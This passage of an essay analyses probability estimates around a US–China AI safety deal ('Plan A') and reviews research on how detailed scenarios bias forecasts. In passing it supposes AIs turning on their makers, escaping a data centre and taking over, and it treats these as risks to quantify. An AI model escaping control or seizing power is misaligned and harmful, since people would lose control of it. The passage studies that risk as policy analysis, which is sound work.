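Kokotajlo described the 15 per cent risk of catastrophe as "conditional on doing Plan A", which may include deals that governments sign and later abandon. If it does, the chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe is 10 per cent times 85 per cent, or 8.5 per cent. Multiplying by 52 per cent as well would count the risk of collapse twice. If the 15 per cent applies only to deals that last, multiplying all three figures is correct, and the chance that governments adopt the plan, the deal lasts and catastrophe is avoided is 4.4 per cent.

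The other published figures give a clue about which reading is right. If the 15 per cent covers everything that happens after adoption, then:

15% = 52% × (risk if the deal lasts) + 48% × (risk if it fails)

Even if a lasting deal carried no risk, the risk after a failed deal could be at most about 31 per cent. That seems too low for Kokotajlo, who expects a failed deal to bring back the kind of race in which AIs would more likely than not turn on their makers. If the risk after a failed deal were 50 per cent, failed deals alone would contribute 24 points to the total risk.

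So either the 15 per cent leaves out most collapses, or he expects many impaired deals to remain useful, or nobody checked that the two numbers were consistent. The last is quite possible, since the estimates were presented as rough. Lifland's figures are easier to reconcile. He puts the risk of misaligned takeover at 28 per cent if the government attempts Plan A, which is what one would get from an 8 per cent risk when the deal lasts and a 50 per cent risk when it fails.

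The 4.4 and 8.5 per cent figures are estimates of the chance that governments adopt Plan A and the world avoids catastrophe. Humanity's total chance of a good future is higher, because things could also turn out well without the plan. If the risk of catastrophe without the plan were 50 per cent, the chance that governments never adopt it and things still turn out well would be 45 per cent, several times either figure.

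### What would the plan change?

To judge whether Plan A is worth pursuing, a reader needs to know how much it would reduce the risk. Subtracting the risk with the plan from the risk without it can mislead, just as comparing wargames with and without a handshake can, because leaders who adopt Plan A would probably be more careful than other leaders even without it. The next table shows 100 imaginary worlds, some with careful leaders and some with reckless ones.

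| Leaders | Plan A? | Worlds | Risk of catastrophe | Expected catastrophes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | Yes | 10 | 15% | 1.5 |
| Careful | No | 30 | 30% | 9 |
| Reckless | No | 60 | 60% | 36 |

The 90 worlds without the plan have 45 expected catastrophes, a risk of 50 per cent. The risk with the plan is 15 per cent, which is 35 points lower. The plan itself accounts for 15 of those points, because only careful leaders adopt it, and they would have faced a risk of 30 per cent without it. The other 20 points come from having careful leaders.

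The error can also make a plan look less helpful than it was. If governments adopt Plan A only after an AI has escaped and done great damage, the worlds with the plan will be the ones where alignment turned out to be hard. Those worlds might look no safer than the others even if the plan helped a lot.

Lifland's comparison avoids part of this problem, because he asks what would happen if the government attempted each plan starting on the same date. But a president who attempts Plan A is a different kind of president from one who lets companies race, and the estimate will reflect that difference unless the forecaster keeps everything else the same. Forecasters could instead ask how the risk would change if the same president, with the same advisers and the same AIs, had chosen another plan.

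### Is a 10 per cent plan worth working on?

Now take the risk as 50 per cent without Plan A and 15 per cent with it, and assume that the whole difference is due to the plan. The 50 per cent is only an illustration. If *p* is the chance of adoption, then:

Total risk = 50% − 35% × *p*

At a 10 per cent chance of adoption, the total risk is 46.5 per cent. Raising the chance to 11 per cent lowers the risk to 46.15 per cent. If the catastrophe killed everyone, that cut of 0.35 percentage points would save about 29 million lives on average. This is the main reason someone might reasonably spend years on a plan that will probably never be adopted.

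The size of the cut doesn't depend on where *p* starts, so going from 3 to 4 per cent is worth as much as going from 40 to 41. A low probability is therefore not in itself a reason against working on a plan, just as it did not settle which policy to choose in the earlier break-even example. A low probability does matter if it is a sign that the chance is hard to raise. A plan may be at 3 per cent because nobody has tried to persuade the relevant people, or because they have heard the arguments and rejected them. Another percentage point is likely to be easy to gain only in the first case.

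A low probability does matter a lot for judging where the remaining danger is. With the figures above, 45 of the 46.5 points of risk are in worlds without Plan A. A safety movement that worked only on the plan would leave almost all of the danger in place, even if it doubled the plan's chances.

The value of an extra point also depends on what Plan A replaces. The table uses Lifland's estimates of the risk of misaligned takeover, including 28 per cent under Plan A, and again treats the differences in risk as causal.

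| Plan replaced | Risk of takeover | Cut in total risk for each point moved to Plan A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D, race | 75% | 0.47 points |
| C, burn the lead | 60% | 0.32 points |
| C with domestic regulation | 55% | 0.27 points |
| B, sabotage China | 50% | 0.22 points |

On this measure, persuading a president who would otherwise have let the companies race therefore achieves about twice as much as persuading one who was already planning sabotage. The measure leaves out war and dictatorship, and including war would probably make replacing Plan B look better.

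The authors disagree about these gaps. Kokotajlo puts the chance of avoiding takeover under Plan D at 10 per cent, while Greenblatt puts it at 55 per cent. Both presumably put the chance under Plan A within the authors' range of 70 to 81 per cent. Shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would therefore cut the risk of takeover by 0.60 to 0.71 points on Kokotajlo's estimate, and by 0.15 to 0.26 points on Greenblatt's. People who see less danger would expect a smaller reduction still. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, found the scenario "so implausible to me that I'm not sure where to start", as Zvi reports, and he rejects the idea that a superintelligence would be close to omnipotent. If the risk without Plan A were 2 per cent and the plan halved it, raising the probability of adoption by one percentage point would cut the risk by only 0.01 points.

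People working towards Plan A could instead work towards a more likely outcome. On Lifland's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to domestic regulation cuts the risk by 0.20 points, less than half as much as moving it to Plan A. But a campaign would reduce the risk more by working on domestic regulation if it could move more than about 2.4 points there for every point it could move to Plan A.

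Technical work can be compared with advocacy in a similar way. If Plan D has a 30 per cent chance, as Kokotajlo and Dean estimate, researchers who cut the risk within that race by ten percentage points would cut the total risk by three points. Advocates would have to shift more than six points of probability from Plan D to Plan A to achieve the same reduction.

Some work helps several plans at once, which makes these comparisons less stark. Kokotajlo thinks China would take American proposals more seriously if the United States had already accepted costly limits on its own companies. If he is right, domestic regulation would reduce the risk directly and also make Plan A more likely. But campaigning for the most ambitious version could make modest regulation harder to pass, if opponents presented every bill as a first step towards Chinese inspectors. Nobody has published an estimate of either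 effect, or of how much work it takes to raise the chance of Plan A by one percentage point.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, a forecast about Plan A can change the outcome, because it can affect the people who would have to carry out the plan. Officials who read that the chance is 3 per cent may decide that preparing inspectors is a waste of money, which makes the deal less likely. A high estimate for Plan D could instead prove wrong because it frightens people into preventing it.

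Such forecasts can still be accurate, as the economist Herbert Simon showed for elections in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* (1954). Voters may react to a published poll, but if their reaction changes smoothly with the published number, at least one number will still be right after they react. For Plan A, suppose the real chance is 5 per cent plus half the published forecast. Publishing 3 per cent makes the real chance 6.5 per cent, and publishing 15 per cent makes it 12.5 per cent. Only a forecast of 10 per cent matches the real chance.

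A forecast of whether rivals will reach an agreement can affect the outcome, so more than one forecast may be right. Each government might prepare for a deal only if it expects the other to prepare. A published forecast of 5 per cent would then lead both to do nothing, while a forecast of 50 per cent would lead both to start work. Either forecast could prove accurate. This gives some support to people who answer doubts about a deal with "not with that attitude". But a higher forecast helps only if it is believable and the governments are waiting for each other, and it won't help if one of them dislikes the terms.

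It is also unclear how far the authors' estimates of 3 to 15 per cent already account for the effect of their own advocacy. They made the estimates knowing they were about to publish and promote the plan. Since then they have added a one-page summary for policymakers, and Kokotajlo has testified before a US Senate subcommittee. If they expected all this, raising the estimates because of it would count its effect twice. They may not have expected other events, such as the September 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the industry should deliberately slow the growth of AI capabilities. That might justify a higher figure than in July, though it might equally point to a slowdown by American companies alone.

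Forecasters could make their estimates more useful by specifying a deadline and giving separate figures for different levels of effort. For example, they could estimate the chance of a verified deal by 2032 if nobody promotes it, if current efforts continue, and if governments first spend $1 billion on inspection equipment. A donor or an official could learn far more about what to do from the differences between those figures than from a single range.

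## Does a detailed scenario distort judgement, and should scenarios carry probabilities at all?

A story can change a reader's probability estimate before they see anyone else's. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely, because one more thing has to come true. Yet experiments since the 1970s suggest that the right detail can make a story seem more likely.

### The forecasters in Istanbul

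In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul estimated the chances of several events in 1983. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though a break following an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason.

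The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman reported this result in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), along with a similar test on 245 Canadian students. The table gives geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

| Who answered | Event alone | Event with a cause added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasters | Break in US–Soviet relations: 0.14% | Soviet invasion of Poland and a break: 0.47% |
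| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically and consumption falls 30%: 0.36% |
| Students | Flood drowns over 1,000 people in North America: 2.2% | Californian earthquake causes such a flood: 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely a break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations would be if the Soviets invaded Poland, and that this fairly high probability raises their estimate that both events will happen. In problems about crimes, adding a motive tended to raise estimates of a crime's probability when the motive explained the act, seemed fairly likely in itself and would not have come to mind unprompted.

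That also fairly describes what a good scenario writer supplies. A reader who doubts that the United States and China will ever sign a deal on AI may find it easier to believe that an AI will escape from a data centre and the two governments will then sign one.

*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that nothing prompted the forecasters to misread "a break" as a break without an invasion, because each group saw only one version of the question. A better defence of the forecasters is that those who read about Poland learned of a danger that the others had overlooked. In that case the mistake may have been the low estimate for a break of any kind, and the added detail improved judgement. The experiment can't rule this out, because it shows that the two averages are inconsistent without showing which is further from the truth.

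Tversky and Kahneman also say that they designed their problems to produce errors, so the results don't show how common such errors are elsewhere. In one problem, the error rate depended heavily on the wording. When asked for percentages, 65 per cent of students gave a higher figure for men who had had a heart attack and were over 55 than for all men who had had a heart attack. When the question asked how many men out of 100 instead, only 25 per cent made this mistake. The figure fell to 11 per cent when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

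Someone presenting a scenario could use this wording to ask readers how many of 100 possible futures include a deal between the two governments, and how many include both an AI escape and a deal. But readers need to see both questions, and the forecasters in Istanbul did not.

A different bias affects plans in particular. According to Tversky and Kahneman, people who judge by scenarios tend to overestimate the chance that a plan will succeed through a series of likely steps, compared with the chance that it will fail in one of many unlikely ways. AI 2040: Plan A partly corrects for this by including branches in which the plan fails, but readers still have to allow for failures those branches don't cover.

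### Imagining an election

Imagining an event may make it seem more likely, even without an explanation of what would cause it. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes an experiment with 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning then thought a Carter victory more likely than did those who imagined Gerald Ford winning. Earlier studies had asked people to explain an event, and researchers had attributed the effect to the causal links people made while explaining it. Carroll thought imagining the event might be enough, because people tend to judge an event more likely when they can picture it easily.

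The AI Futures Project warns of the same effect in its post on scenario scrutiny. Imagining can also change what people do. In an experiment from the early 1980s, homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe later. An advocate might welcome that effect, since a senator who has pictured inspectors in a data centre may be more willing to vote for inspections. But that extra willingness would have nothing to do with whether the plan works.

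The students were guessing about a close election, and their opinions were probably less firm than those of specialists. But Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent 20 years measuring the accuracy of political experts, found that specialists were, if anything, easier to sway.

### Tetlock's 158 per cent

Working through scenarios can distort experts' probability estimates, although scenario consultants often claim that imagining more futures cures overconfidence. Tetlock tested this claim for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) by having experts work through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of Japan's economy. Beforehand, the probabilities they gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100 per cent, as they should. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158 per cent, according to the economics website Econlib (2006). Scaling that total back to 100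 per cent would reduce a 30 per cent estimate to 19 per cent.

In a review of Tetlock's book, LeCompte reports that more detailed scenarios inflated probability estimates more. The inflation was also greater for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same, and greater for specialists than for well-informed outsiders. Tetlock divides experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. Foxes usually forecast better, but the scenario exercises inflated their estimates more. When Tetlock pointed out the inconsistency, hedgehogs tended to return to their original numbers, while foxes tended to move towards the relative odds they had formed during the exercise.

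Tetlock's results should worry people who write scenarios for policymakers. The readers these writers most want are open-minded specialists, who, according to his results, are also the most likely to overestimate the chance of a dramatic change after reading a detailed account of it.

It is less clear that the exercises made forecasts worse. Econlib stresses that experts raised their probabilities for events that never happened, but LeCompte calls the evidence on accuracy limited. If most of the changes in an exercise don't happen, any method that makes change seem more likely will score badly. The same method might have done well with experts on the Soviet Union in 1988, three years before it collapsed.

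Inconsistent numbers are also fairly easy to repair. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* tested analysts whose estimates were similarly inconsistent, changing with how finely the question divided the possibilities. A standard technique for weighing competing hypotheses didn't make them more accurate, but adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up properly and then averaging across analysts cut the average error by 61 per cent. This method needs stated probabilities, so it can't correct readers who have only a vague feeling that a deal now seems more likely.

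### What scenarios do well

Tversky and Kahneman objected to using scenarios as the main tool for estimating probabilities. They thought scenarios could still stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome was feasible and set limits on an estimate. Writing a scenario can also expose a missing step, as the Plan A team found with verification technology.

Scenarios can also make people less certain. In experiments in the 1990s, people estimated a future quantity and gave a range they were 90 per cent sure contained it, both before and after a scenario exercise. Paul Schoemaker, who ran one of the first of these studies, found that the ranges generally widened. That is usually an improvement, because most people's ranges are too narrow. In Tetlock's exercises, experts also remembered their own earlier forecasts somewhat more accurately when they worked through how past events might have gone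 differently.

In an interview about the book, Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that political experts are very good at asking questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options, but not very good at forecasting. This suggests that experts should write the scenarios and people with good forecasting records should estimate the probabilities. Tetlock later helped to run a forecasting tournament for American intelligence agencies. The organisers taught some forecasters to build scenarios, and in the same training warned them against predicting too much change and against letting the probabilities of competing outcomes add up to more than 100 per cent.

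### Plausible or probable?

Many scenario planners avoid probabilities and ask only that a scenario be plausible. Shell left probabilities out of its scenarios in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because assigning them properly requires a complete list of outcomes, and nobody can list everything that might happen over several decades.

But "plausible" needs its own definition. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) proposes that a scenario is plausible enough if there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable". A US–China deal and a war over Taiwan could both meet this minimum standard, so it would not help a government with money to prepare for only one of them decide which to choose.

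People may also hear "plausible" as another word for "probable". Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, showed 264 graduates diagrams of what might drive British house prices and Covid deaths. The participants then gave a high and a low value for the following year. Depending on the group, the instructions asked for "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" values. For house prices, the gap between high and low averaged roughly £76,000 for "probable", £91,000 for "plausible" and £193,000 for "surprising". The difference between "probable" and "plausible" was small for house prices and not statistically significant for Covid deaths.

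The participants weren't experts and spent about 20 minutes on the task, whereas real scenario teams can argue for months. Still, if a writer calls a scenario plausible to avoid making a claim about likelihood, readers may take it as one anyway. Derbyshire and colleagues recommend asking directly for surprising outcomes. A team testing Plan A could ask for a surprising way for the deal to end, since asking for a plausible one may produce only the failures everyone already expects.

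Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, trace the history of both terms and reject the idea that planners must choose between them. Their argument is conceptual and they call their findings tentative, but a team can apply it by using plausibility to decide which scenarios to write and probability to decide how much to spend on each.

### Schneider against Grübler and Nakicenovic

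In 2001, climate scientists argued publicly about whether scenarios should carry probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had just published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse-gas emissions. Their authors said it was impossible to assign a likelihood to any of them. The IPCC then used some of these scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100, again without saying which part of the range was most likely.

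The climatologist Stephen Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, argued that experts had to assess how likely serious warming was, because otherwise users would make up their own probabilities. For example, a user who treats every value in the IPCC's warming range as equally likely gets a 30 per cent chance of more than 4.5°C, while one who assumes that the middle is most likely, with the chance falling steadily to zero at each end, gets about 17 per cent. The IPCC made neither assumption. In July 2001, two climate researchers who wanted probabilities for warming treated 35 of the emissions scenarios as equally likely, because the IPCC had given them no better basis for weighting them.

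Grübler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied that researchers should study all the possible outcomes and not guess which is most likely. Nakicenovic had led the work on the 40 scenarios. The two researchers objected to treating social choices like physical frequencies. Better data can help scientists estimate the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide more precisely, because it is a physical quantity, but future emissions depend on decisions that people haven't made yet, that influence one another and that may change in response to the forecast. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) still described the question as a matter of considerable debate.

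Both sides have a point, but the claim that nobody can put probabilities on social choices seems too strong. Elections are social choices, and forecasters estimate the probabilities of their outcomes with some success. A probability can express how strongly the evidence supports a belief about a single event, even if the event has no measurable frequency. The objection is much stronger when the evidence is thin and the date is distant. It is a fairly ordinary political question whether a new American president will offer China a deal by the end of 2029, but asking whether the deal will last until 2040, in an economy transformed by AI, is more like asking about emissions in 2100.

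Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) questioned Schneider's remedy in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, arguing that decision-makers tend to believe the experts whose probabilities suit their values and priorities. If so, publishing expert estimates won't stop politicians from choosing a convenient number, and may only give them an expert to cite. This seems likely for AI, where a senator could find a respectable researcher to support almost any estimate of the risk.

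Lempert and colleagues don't reject probabilities, but they distinguish those that describe the world from those that help to compare policies, such as a break-even chance of an agreement. Readers may mistake the second kind for a fact about the future. Leaving out the forecast doesn't remove the analysts' political judgement, because their sense of what is politically possible also affects which policies they compare.

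### Whose decision is it?

Part of the dispute disappears once the scenario's user is specified, because a policy that one planner chooses can be an outside condition for another. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program advises scenario writers to treat only other people's decisions as uncertainties. An American president can therefore use an estimate of how likely China is to accept a deal, but not of how likely she is to offer one. A donor can use both estimates.

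Mixing the user's own decisions with other people's can make an argument circular. The Program gives the example of scenarios that leave out very high emissions because they assume governments will cut them. If officials then use those scenarios to argue that strict cuts are unnecessary, they rely on a decision while arguing against it. Similarly, an AI forecaster might give a low risk of catastrophe because he is confident that governments would step in if the danger became obvious, and a legislator might quote the low figure as a reason not to step in. A forecast for legislators should therefore give separate risks with and without a new law.

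Plan A has many kinds of reader, which makes it harder to decide whether to include probabilities. A foundation could use an estimate of American willingness to choose its grants, a Chinese official could use the same estimate to judge how seriously to take an American offer, and a White House adviser could use it as an excuse to do nothing.

### No number, one number or several

Without a probability, readers can't tell how likely the writer thinks a scenario is. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) notes that "might happen" can mean anything from a 10 to a 90 per cent chance, depending on the context. Vague forecasts are also hard to prove wrong. If there is no deal by 2035, someone who had called Plan A "plausible enough to aim for" could say that a deal almost happened or will happen eventually. Omitting numbers matters less in an exploratory scenario, which is meant to make people consider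 something they had ignored, than in a plan that requires years of work and a large budget.

A single probability for a whole scenario doesn't show the reasons behind it. Two readers could both give a US–China deal an 8 per cent chance for different reasons.

| | First reader | Second reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The United States offers a deal | 10% | 80% |
| China accepts, if there is an offer | 80% | 10% |
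| The two countries sign | 8% | 8% |
| They sign, if an offer becomes 10 points likelier | 16% | 9% |
| They sign, if acceptance becomes 10 points likelier | 9% | 16% |

These two hypothetical readers seem to agree, but the first should spend the next two years in Washington, while the second should work on terms the Chinese government could accept.

Conditional probabilities at each branch would reveal the disagreement. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops in which subject experts and skilled forecasters estimated the chance of escalation within specific crises that policymakers might face. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) proposes a slightly different way to combine scenario planning with forecasting. Planners write several scenarios, then ask forecasters about nearer events that would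 show which one the world was heading towards.

These numbers can also spoil the story, as the AI Futures Project shows with the sentence "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". Putting them in notes beside the text would solve that. A harder problem is that each branch invites the inflation that Tetlock found, because a writer can describe three vivid responses from Beijing and forget the dull ones. Every branch therefore needs an entry for "something else", and its probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent. Writers should also assign probabilities only to the branches on which the plan depends.

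Many conditional forecasts will also never be tested. If an American offer has a 10 per cent chance of being made, nine times out of ten nobody will find out whether the estimate of China's response was any good. Forecasters can partly make up for this by adding questions that will be settled soon, such as whether Beijing will agree to a joint trial of inspection equipment by the end of 2027.
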